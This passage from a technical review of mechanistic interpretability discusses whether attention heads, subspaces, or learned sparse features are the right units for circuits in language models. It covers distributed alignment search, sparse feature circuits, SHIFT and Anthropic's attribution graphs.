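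IOI and Colored Objects may also share only their last step. Both end by copying a word from the prompt, so we should expect some overlap in mover heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own comparison of two tasks with yes/no answers, which could share the processing of the answer but not the reasoning before it.

Larger models complicate the case for heads as reusable parts. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each of two tasks and found that the tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the XL heads still played the same role in both tasks, so the tasks may share an algorithm even when their most important heads differ.

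To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, researchers can ablate it and measure how much performance drops on other tasks. This test is more direct than measuring overlap between circuits, which cannot settle the question alone. When Li and Subramani ran it, they found that component-level circuits were not task-specific.

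## The case for dividing attention heads

An attention head can be the wrong node for two reasons. One head may have several unrelated roles, in which case a circuit needs nodes smaller than a head. Several heads may also share one role, in which case a circuit needs nodes that span several heads.

### Heads with several roles

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that turn an item in an ordered list into the next item, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They ran tokens from eight kinds of list through each head's OV part, and called the head a successor head if it favoured the next item for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in models with as few as 31 million and as many as 12 billion parameters.

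That test uses only lists, so it cannot reveal what else a head does. Gould and colleagues therefore took the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 (which they write L12H0), and ran it on 128 random passages of ordinary text. At each token, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then sorted the places where the head helped into four categories:

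- **Succession.** The text "14- and" continues with "15".
- **Acronyms.** The text "Microsoft Test Manager (" continues with "MT".
- **Greater-than.** The next token comes later in a list than one the head attends to, but not immediately after it.
- **Copying.** The next token repeats an earlier one that the head attends to.

Succession accounted for 38% of the head's total benefit, and 29% fitted none of the four categories. Acronyms are the best evidence of a second role, since completing one has little to do with counting. Copying is weaker evidence because it made up almost none of the cases in which head 12.0 mattered more than any other head. The rule for detecting it was also loose, since the next token only had to be among the five the head attended to most.

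Researchers found a similar head in a four-layer transformer without MLP layers. Depending on the context, it attends to the preceding tokens, acts as an induction head, or links one line of code to an earlier line with deeper indentation. The researchers wrote prompts for each role, then forced the head to attend only to the token that marks the start of the text. This reduced the share of prompts on which the model's top prediction was correct from 93% to 25% for induction, from 100% to 4% for indentation, and from 100% to 80% for the preceding token. Someone who studied the circuit for only one of these tasks would have given the head a misleading label.

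The problem also occurs in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a head that earlier research had studied for its part in measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, the head also links the two tokens of a year (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words. When Luger and colleagues reduced the head's queries, keys and outputs to a few dimensions, the three behaviours formed separate clusters in each.

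### A survey of 144 heads

These heads could be exceptions. To find out how common they are, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined every head in GPT-2 small. They trained one SAE per layer on the outputs of all twelve heads, laid end to end as a list of 768 numbers. Each learned feature is a direction in this list, so it divides into twelve slices of 64 numbers, one for each head. If $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, the head's share of the feature is

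$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If one slice has length 0.6, four others have length 0.1 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 0.6 / 1.0 = 60%.

For each head, Krzyzanowski examined the text that activated the ten features with the highest shares. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, or 90%, had features that seemed to belong to at least two different tasks.

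Kissane and colleagues confirmed one of these cases without using the SAEs. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses. The group built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 reduced performance the most on both sets.

Kissane and colleagues warn that ten features are a small sample and that the ranking is imperfect. If one role dominates a head's top ten, the head may appear to have only that role. The 14 candidates are therefore weak evidence that single-role heads exist, and the true share of polysemantic heads could be above 90%.

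The estimate could also be too high, because the count depends on how broadly one describes a role. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic or setting of the text. Krzyzanowski labelled the head polysemantic because some of the settings were unrelated, but acknowledged that it could equally be a general "context" head with one role.

Like the toy head earlier, a polysemantic head is too coarse a node only when an investigator wants to explain more than one of its roles. A circuit for completing acronyms can keep head 12.0 as one node.

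### Finding directions inside a head

Heads are easier to divide than neurons. As Luger and colleagues point out, a neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head in GPT-2 small can write in up to 64 dimensions, so it can give each role its own direction. A head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition, and when it is, dividing it into subspaces should separate its roles. Luger and colleagues have not established whether this is true of their line-width head.

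One way to find the directions uses only the head's weights. Singular value decomposition rewrites the OV matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, w_i\, r_i^\top$$

Here the $r_i$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the $w_i$ are too, and $\sigma_i$ gives the strength of each piece. If the head attends entirely to a position whose stream vector is $x$, its output is

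$$\sum_i \sigma_i\,(r_i \cdot x)\, w_i$$

so piece $i$ reads how much of $r_i$ is present and writes that amount, scaled by $\sigma_i$, along $w_i$. Each piece can serve as a node that an experimenter ablates separately.

*Beyond Components* (2025) extends this idea to the QK part and to MLP layers. In head 9.6, one of the name movers in the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), it reports distinct directions for separating meanings, marking important entities and starting sequences, so the label "name mover" describes only part of what the head does.

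Singular value decomposition needs no prompts and no hypothesis, but its pieces may not match the head's roles. The directions have to be perpendicular, so the method mixes up roles whose directions aren't perpendicular. And if two pieces have equal strength, rotating both by the same angle gives another decomposition that fits the weights just as well.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts instead from a hypothesis about what the head represents. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Applied to a head, it works as follows:

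1. Choose a variable that the head might carry, such as the position of the repeated name, and a simple causal model of the task that contains this variable.
2. Take a base prompt and a source prompt. Use the causal model to work out the right answer to the base prompt if the variable had its value from the source prompt.
3. Run both prompts and save the head's activations, $h_b$ and $h_s$. Run the base prompt again, replacing the head's activation with
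$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + U U^\top (h_s - h_b)$$
where the columns of $U$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1. This swaps the part of the activation inside the subspace and leaves the rest alone.
4. Compare the model's output with the answer from step 2 and adjust $U$ by gradient descent. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure on new prompt pairs how often the swap produces the predicted answer.

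The toy head from earlier, with output $h = a\,u + b\,v$ and a task 1 score of $2a$, shows what the training does. In $(a, b)$ coordinates, the base activation is (2, 1) and the source activation is (0, 5). Swapping only $a$ should give (0, 1) and a score of 0. If the search starts with the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the result is different. The source minus the base is (−2, 4), and its part along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the new activation is (3, 2) and the score is 6. Gradient descent then turns the direction towards $u$ until the score reaches 0.

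One pair of prompts is not enough to identify $u$. The direction $(1, -2)/\sqrt{5}$ also gives a score of 0 on this pair, because it points along the difference between the two activations, so patching along it copies everything, including $b$. DAS needs prompt pairs in which $a$ and $b$ vary independently. Researchers have also found subspaces in the heads of the IOI circuit.

### When a swapped subspace misleads

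Because DAS searches for any direction that produces the desired output, it may find one that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised this objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They argued that swapping a subspace can activate a dormant pathway, a direction that later layers read but that normally carries no information.

A small network similar to their example shows the effect. For an input $x$, a node's activation is $(x, 0, x)$. One later neuron reads the second number and another reads the third, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The output therefore equals $x$, which reaches it only through the third number. The first number also varies with $x$, but later layers ignore it. The second number would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. The table shows what happens when the base has $x = 1$ and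 the source has $x = 5$.

| What the experimenter swaps | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping along the last direction changes the output from 1 to 5, exactly as if the model had received the source input. The swap does this by taking the variation in the first number, which has no effect on the output, and moving half of it into the second number, which does affect the output. An experimenter might therefore wrongly conclude that this direction represents $x$.

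Makelov and colleagues proposed a check in which the experimenter removes the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, then repeats the swap. If the subspace is genuine, the effect should survive. Here, the check removes the first number, which no later neuron reads, and swapping the remaining second number has no effect.

They reported such illusions in real language models on two tasks, IOI and factual recall. On IOI they also found a subspace they considered genuine, in a place that earlier circuit analysis had pointed to, so they did not reject subspace patching altogether. They concluded that a successful swap needs support from other evidence.

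In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers intuitive explanations that most researchers would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

A good explanation could fail the check. Suppose that a node's activation is $(p, q)$, the output is $p - q$, and $p$ and $q$ are equal on every prompt in the experiment. If the base is (2, 2) and the source is (5, 5), replacing the base's first number with the source's gives (5, 2) and an output of 3, as expected if the first number represents $p$. But the first axis is an equal mixture of the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Later layers ignore $(1, 1)$, because adding the same amount to both numbers does not change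 their difference. They do read $(1, -1)$, but the activation's component in that direction is zero on all these prompts. The check would therefore classify the first number as an illusion, although it does hold $p$.

Both toy networks have a pathway that is dormant on the prompts tested, so those prompts cannot distinguish them, but a wider set can. When $p$ and $q$ differ, the direction $(1, -1)$ in one network carries information that the output depends on, whereas the second number in the other network is zero for every input. Wu and colleagues' objection therefore makes the check less reliable as an automatic verdict, but a subspace that works only through a pathway dormant on all natural text is still weak evidence of how the model normally computes its answer.

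### Roles that several heads share

Dividing heads does not help if a role belongs to no single head. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a simple form of sharing in the way Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each head's output by the tokens it came from. At the last position, a head writes

$$\sum_j A_j\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

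where $A_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $x_j$ is the stream vector there. The terms for the subject ("The Colosseum") and for the relation ("is in the country of") are separate, and each makes its own contribution to the logit of "Italy".

Chughtai and colleagues defined subject heads as those that get more than ten times as much of this logit from the subject as from the relation, on average over prompts with the same relation. Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and mixed heads are in between. Subject heads retrieve facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. For example, one still raises the logit of "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads raise the logits of many countries regardless of the subject.

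Adding the heads' contributions together gives the right answer. Suppose a subject head adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then gets 4 and the others get 2, although each head raised its two candidates equally. A mixed head makes both contributions itself, so a circuit can represent it as two nodes, one for each group of source tokens, without training anything to find them.

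Here each head still has an understandable job. Sharing a task is more troublesome when the heads make sense only together. This can happen because later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. If two heads have the same attention pattern, any part of one head's OV matrix could move to the other without changing the layer's output, as long as both matrices still fit within the heads' 64 dimensions. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes small transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden processes. The models kept the processes in perpendicular directions of the residual stream, but their heads did not always divide the work in the same way. Some specialised in one process, some cooperated on one, and some handled several.

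Researchers call the general version of this idea attention superposition. Elementary attention operations may outnumber the available heads, much as features may outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so that one head contributes to several operations and one operation involves several heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, suspect that this happens in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer that learned labels for 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, though they call their evidence preliminary. A shortage of heads may not be the only cause. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* identifies another pressure, which arises when what the model should copy from one token depends on tokens that the copying head is not attending to, so that several heads have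 to combine their outputs.

### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to recover these operations directly. Their method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), replaces an attention layer with thousands of small units, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The activation of unit $h$ at position $i$ is

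$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j)$$

where $A_{ij}^h$ is the unit's attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $w_v^h$ is the direction that it reads. Only the $K$ units with the largest activations write to the stream, so the output is

$$\sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

with $w_o^h$ the direction that unit $h$ writes. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and that of the original layer. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of each layer, and 64 are active at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replace 32 heads, and 128 are active.

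Some Lorsa units resemble known heads, including name movers and successor heads, but are more specific. On the prompt "36+62=" in Llama, three units carry the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. In an automated test of how well short descriptions predict a unit's activity, Lorsa units scored about the same as SAE features, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties.

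The units are not fully independent. He et al. found that reducing the dimension of the queries and keys hurt performance, so they kept these at full size and made groups of units share them. The 6,000 units in a Pythia layer have only 96 distinct attention patterns. Each group is therefore almost an ordinary head whose output directions activate separately, and some groups contain units with no obvious connection between them. A multitoken transcoder, described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, instead gives each feature its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns.

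He and colleagues report that about 25% of their units are spread over several of the original heads. This is the most direct figure available for how often heads share a role, but it does not establish attention superposition. One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction for the word "you", and this computation is split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, so a researcher could have found the behaviour by studying either one. Luger and colleagues ask for stricter evidence, a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are viewed together. They suspect that such cases exist, but wrote in May 2026 that there was "no confirmed example in a real LLM". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that components of the weights also typically span several heads.

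### When division goes too far

Luger and colleagues also point out a drawback of methods in which each unit writes a single direction. Copying induction follows one rule, to repeat whatever followed the current token last time, but it can write as many directions as there are tokens to copy, so these methods have to split it into many units. The catalogue by He and colleagues has separate induction units for "ve", for last names and for abbreviations. The units may be accurate, but they hide the simple rule that covers them all.

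Evidence from another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 suggests that the whole head is sometimes the right node. Earlier researchers had identified it as the head that selects the answer to a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues found that it also helps the model repeat relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogue. The features differ between these cases and are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, which would normally suggest separate roles. But the head's key matrix maps the features for "this is the relevant content" close together, so the head responds to them in much the same way. Their best guess is that the head has one role that needs many dimensions, though they examined only a handful of examples and do not yet have a description precise enough to test.

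## The case for learned features

Distributed alignment search finds a direction only for a variable that a researcher has already thought of, and singular value decomposition finds at most 64 directions in a head of GPT-2 small. Learned features have neither limit. The argument for using them as nodes starts from superposition. If a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all line up with its neurons or divide neatly among its heads. Some neurons and heads will then mix concepts, so a circuit's nodes should be the directions instead.

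Marks and colleagues argue that researchers should not have to choose the concepts in advance, because methods that start from a hypothesis work poorly when the model solves a problem in a way nobody anticipated. Researchers should therefore search for directions without labels, which is possible if each token involves only a few of the model's concepts. The right directions are then those that can reconstruct any activation using only a few at a time.

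### Training a sparse dictionary

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, then tries to recover $x$ from the list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E(x - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature, and $b_E$ and $b_D$ are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

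$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, so it penalises using many features at once. Marks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and trained each dictionary on about 2 billion tokens of ordinary text. They fixed the length of every column of $W_D$ at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by making the activations tiny and the columns very long.

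The penalty makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate every feature. If only one feature is needed and its strength is $a$, training minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $f$ is the autoencoder's estimate of that strength. The best value is $f = a - \lambda/2$.

The penalty can also cause training to merge concepts into one feature. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and are both active at strength 2. A dictionary with one feature for each concept has a penalty of $4\lambda$. A dictionary with a single feature for the combination reconstructs the activation equally well, with a penalty of only $\sqrt{8}\,\lambda \approx 2.8\lambda$. If the two concepts nearly always occur together, training favours the merged feature, even if the model treats them separately.

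An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. This is a problem for MLP layers, because an earlier feature influences a later one through thousands of nonlinear neurons. With a ReLU nonlinearity, raising a neuron's input from −2 to −1 has no effect on its output, but raising it from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1. The connection strength between two SAE features on either side of an MLP layer therefore changes from prompt to prompt.

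A transcoder avoids this by learning to imitate the layer. It has the same structure as an SAE, but it reads the MLP layer's input $x$ and predicts its output $y$:

$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, point out that this gives the connections between features fixed weights. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and writes along the direction $d_i$, and a later transcoder feature $j$ reads along $e_j$, feature $i$ directly contributes $f_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$ to the input of $j$ at the same token. If the dot product is 0.7, an activation of 2 contributes 1.4 and an activation of 3 contributes 2.1, on any prompt. So if feature $i$ was the main cause of $j$ on one prompt, it will probably activate $j$ when it is active on another, unless a different feature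 suppresses $j$.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues used SAEs to build circuits for two models, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. They trained their own SAEs for the first and used publicly available ones for the second. Their method takes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees", and a metric $m$, such as the log probability of "have" minus that of "has". It then works as follows:

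1. Write each attention output, MLP output and residual stream vector as
$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$
where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The sum equals $x$ exactly, so rewriting the activation leaves the model's output unchanged. Every feature activation and every error term at each token position becomes a node.
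2. Estimate the effect on $m$ of changing each node from its value on the first prompt, $a_{\text{clean}}$, to its value on the second, $a_{\text{patch}}$. The estimate uses integrated gradients, the averaging that EAP-IG applies to edges between heads, with $N = 10$ points between the two values:
$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \,\Big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\right)(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$
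3. Average the estimates over all the pairs, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold $T_N$ in absolute value.
4. Estimate the effect of each edge from a node $u$ to a later node $d$ as
$$\nabla_d m \;\nabla_u d\; (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$
holding every node between them constant, so that the estimate covers only the direct influence of $u$ on $d$. Keep the edges above a second threshold $T_E$, which in the published agreement circuits is about a tenth of $T_N$.

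If the prompts follow a template, the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes. On ordinary text, where positions have no fixed meaning, the method sums a feature's effects over all positions and treats the feature as one node.

### The agreement benchmark

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of subject-verb agreement:

| Structure | Example | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
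| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do / does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

On held-out prompts, feature circuits of about 100 nodes preserved most of Pythia-70M's performance, and circuits of about 500 preserved most of Gemma-2-2B's. Neuron circuits (Marks and colleagues count any single coordinate of an activation as a neuron) needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and about 50,000 in Gemma to preserve half. The feature circuits also did well on completeness, since ablating a few of their nodes left the models unable to do the task.

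Some of the faithfulness of these small circuits comes from the error nodes, which are much coarser than features. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the models. The test also skipped the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test prompts contained different words.

Marks and colleagues read and labelled every feature in a smaller circuit for agreement across a relative clause. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others promote a matching verb form. Other features detect where the clause starts and ends, and a second pathway uses them to carry the subject's number past the nearer noun, "teacher". Gemma-2-2B also has features that track the number of a noun phrase and stay active until the phrase ends. In both models, this circuit and the one for prepositional phrases share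 over 85% of their features, so the models handle the two structures in much the same way.

To keep the labelling manageable, the researchers raised the node threshold until the circuits had 86 nodes for Pythia-70M and 223 for Gemma-2-2B. Both circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the algorithm that people read from the graph accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour. The circuits with high faithfulness were larger, and nobody labelled their nodes one by one.

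Marks and colleagues also found tasks automatically, by grouping samples of text on which Pythia-70M behaves similarly, and built a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, the model continues numbered lists. The circuit for this group combines features that move from any item to the next with narrower features that copy a number after a repeated label. For example, after "A3 … A", one feature retrieves the 3 and another turns it into 4. A researcher who wrote prompts to study counting might have missed the copying. However, the evidence from these circuits is mostly illustrative, and Marks and colleagues describe evaluating them as an open problem.

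### Removing an unwanted cue

If the nodes of a circuit are meaningful, a person should be able to decide which ones the model ought to use. Marks and colleagues tested this with a method they call SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a simple classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was male and every nurse was female, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly. SHIFT then went through four steps:

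1. Find the feature circuit behind the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data, with those features still at zero.

The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia-70M circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma-2-2B circuit. They then tested the classifiers on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "gender" is the share of people whose gender the classifier's output matches, so 50% means it ignores gender. "Worst group" is its accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately of the four.

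| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

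With retraining, SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data itself. Ablating the same number of random features made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the choice of features. The best competing method, which also needed no balanced data, reached 67.7% accuracy on the worst group for Pythia and 86.7% for Gemma. On Gemma, it did better than SHIFT without retraining but worse than SHIFT with retraining.

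This is good evidence that people can use the features, because a mistaken label would have led them to remove the wrong features. It is weaker evidence that SHIFT would expose a cue nobody suspected. The method doesn't require knowing the cue, but the people who judged the features had designed the dataset and knew that the cue was gender.

### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

Sparse feature circuits estimate their edges with gradients. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced a method that makes the edges exact by replacing the parts of the model that are hard to trace. The method produces an attribution graph, which explains why the model gave a particular output on one prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

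The replacement for the MLP layers is a cross-layer transcoder. In an ordinary transcoder, each feature helps to predict the output of one MLP layer. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions that those features write at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty of

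$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the directions that feature $i$ of layer $\ell$ writes, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one.

Cross-layer features shorten the graphs because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into layer 1 features. For another analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. The collapsed steps may be real steps in the model, so the simpler graph can be less accurate.

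The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. The largest for a smaller, 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the smaller model's MLP layers with this transcoder, its top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

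A replacement that matches on half the prompts is too unreliable to explain a particular output, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token position. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original model's run. Normalisation rescales the stream before it enters each block. The corrected model reproduces every activation exactly on that prompt, though it may respond differently to an intervention.

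### Edges and pruning

The nodes of an attribution graph are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries whatever $s$ writes at layer $\ell$ to the token position and layer of $t$, adding up every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

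Suppose that $s$ is active at strength 4 on an earlier token, and that only one head connects the two positions, with an attention weight of 0.5. If the head's OV part maps the direction of $s$ to a vector whose dot product with the direction of $t$ is 0.6, the edge from $s$ to $t$ is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the other edges into $t$ are 2.0 and −0.7, the total input to $t$ is 2.5, and $t$ is active if this exceeds its threshold. The edges into a feature always add up to its total input.

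This is why the attention patterns have to stay frozen. If the weight of 0.5 also depended on $s$, doubling the activation of $s$ might not double its contribution, and no single number could describe the edge. But with the patterns frozen, the graph doesn't show why the head attended to that token.

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$. The influence of one node on another, over paths of any length, is then an entry of

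$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If 75% of the input to the output token comes from feature P, and 80% of the input to P comes from feature R, then R's influence on the output through P is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. It then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, or hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

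Researchers choose how much of the graph to keep by setting thresholds. The table shows the effect of different thresholds on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG". The score, which Ameisen and colleagues call completeness, measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens that remain in the graph. A higher score is better, unlike with the completeness defined earlier.

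| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

People usually read the pruned graph after grouping its features into supernodes.

### Checking a graph

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues set a group of features to the negative of their normal activations and calculate how the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers would change. They then run the rest of the original model from those changed outputs, keeping its attention patterns frozen, and observe the effect.

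One test used the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the graph, some features respond to the last digits and lead to features for "the sum ends in 5". Others respond to the approximate size of the two numbers and lead to features for a sum near 92. The two pathways combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the features for the last digit of the sum weakened, while those for its size stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change, but not its new value.

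Part of the agreement in such tests is automatic. With attention frozen, reducing a feature almost has to reduce the features it feeds directly, because the edges come from the same fixed weights. The tests are informative only about later steps. If A activates B, B activates C, and C raises a word's logit, a test can show whether suppressing A also affects C and the logit. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the successes look stronger.

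A more systematic check used 20 prompts and ablated every feature in each graph. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically. In further experiments, predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later. The evidence therefore supports individual steps of a graph better than long chains of steps.

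### What the graphs add to component circuits

Patching compares a matched pair of prompts, but an attribution graph needs only one, so it can include information that the pair would share. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one pathway from "plays" and "sport" that promotes sports in general, and another from the name that promotes basketball. Patching in a different athlete would reveal the second pathway but probably not the first. Component-level methods can still find this structure. Chughtai and colleagues did so by splitting each head's output by source token.

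Learned features help more with MLP layers than with attention heads. Researchers can examine which tokens a head attends to, but an MLP layer offers no similar clue to its role. For the addition problem, a component-level circuit could show that certain MLP layers matter, but not that one pathway carries the last digit and another carries the approximate size.

Features can also show an intermediate step that is not in the prompt. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) built similar graphs with ordinary transcoders for five open models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. They gave the models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The graphs contained features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote "an", and these led to features that promote the right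 article.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested the connection by changing the features' values. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had failed to choose "an", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, whereas boosting random features did not. The interventions had little effect on prompts that called for "a", the more common article. Only the largest of the five models, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably, but models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had some of the same features.

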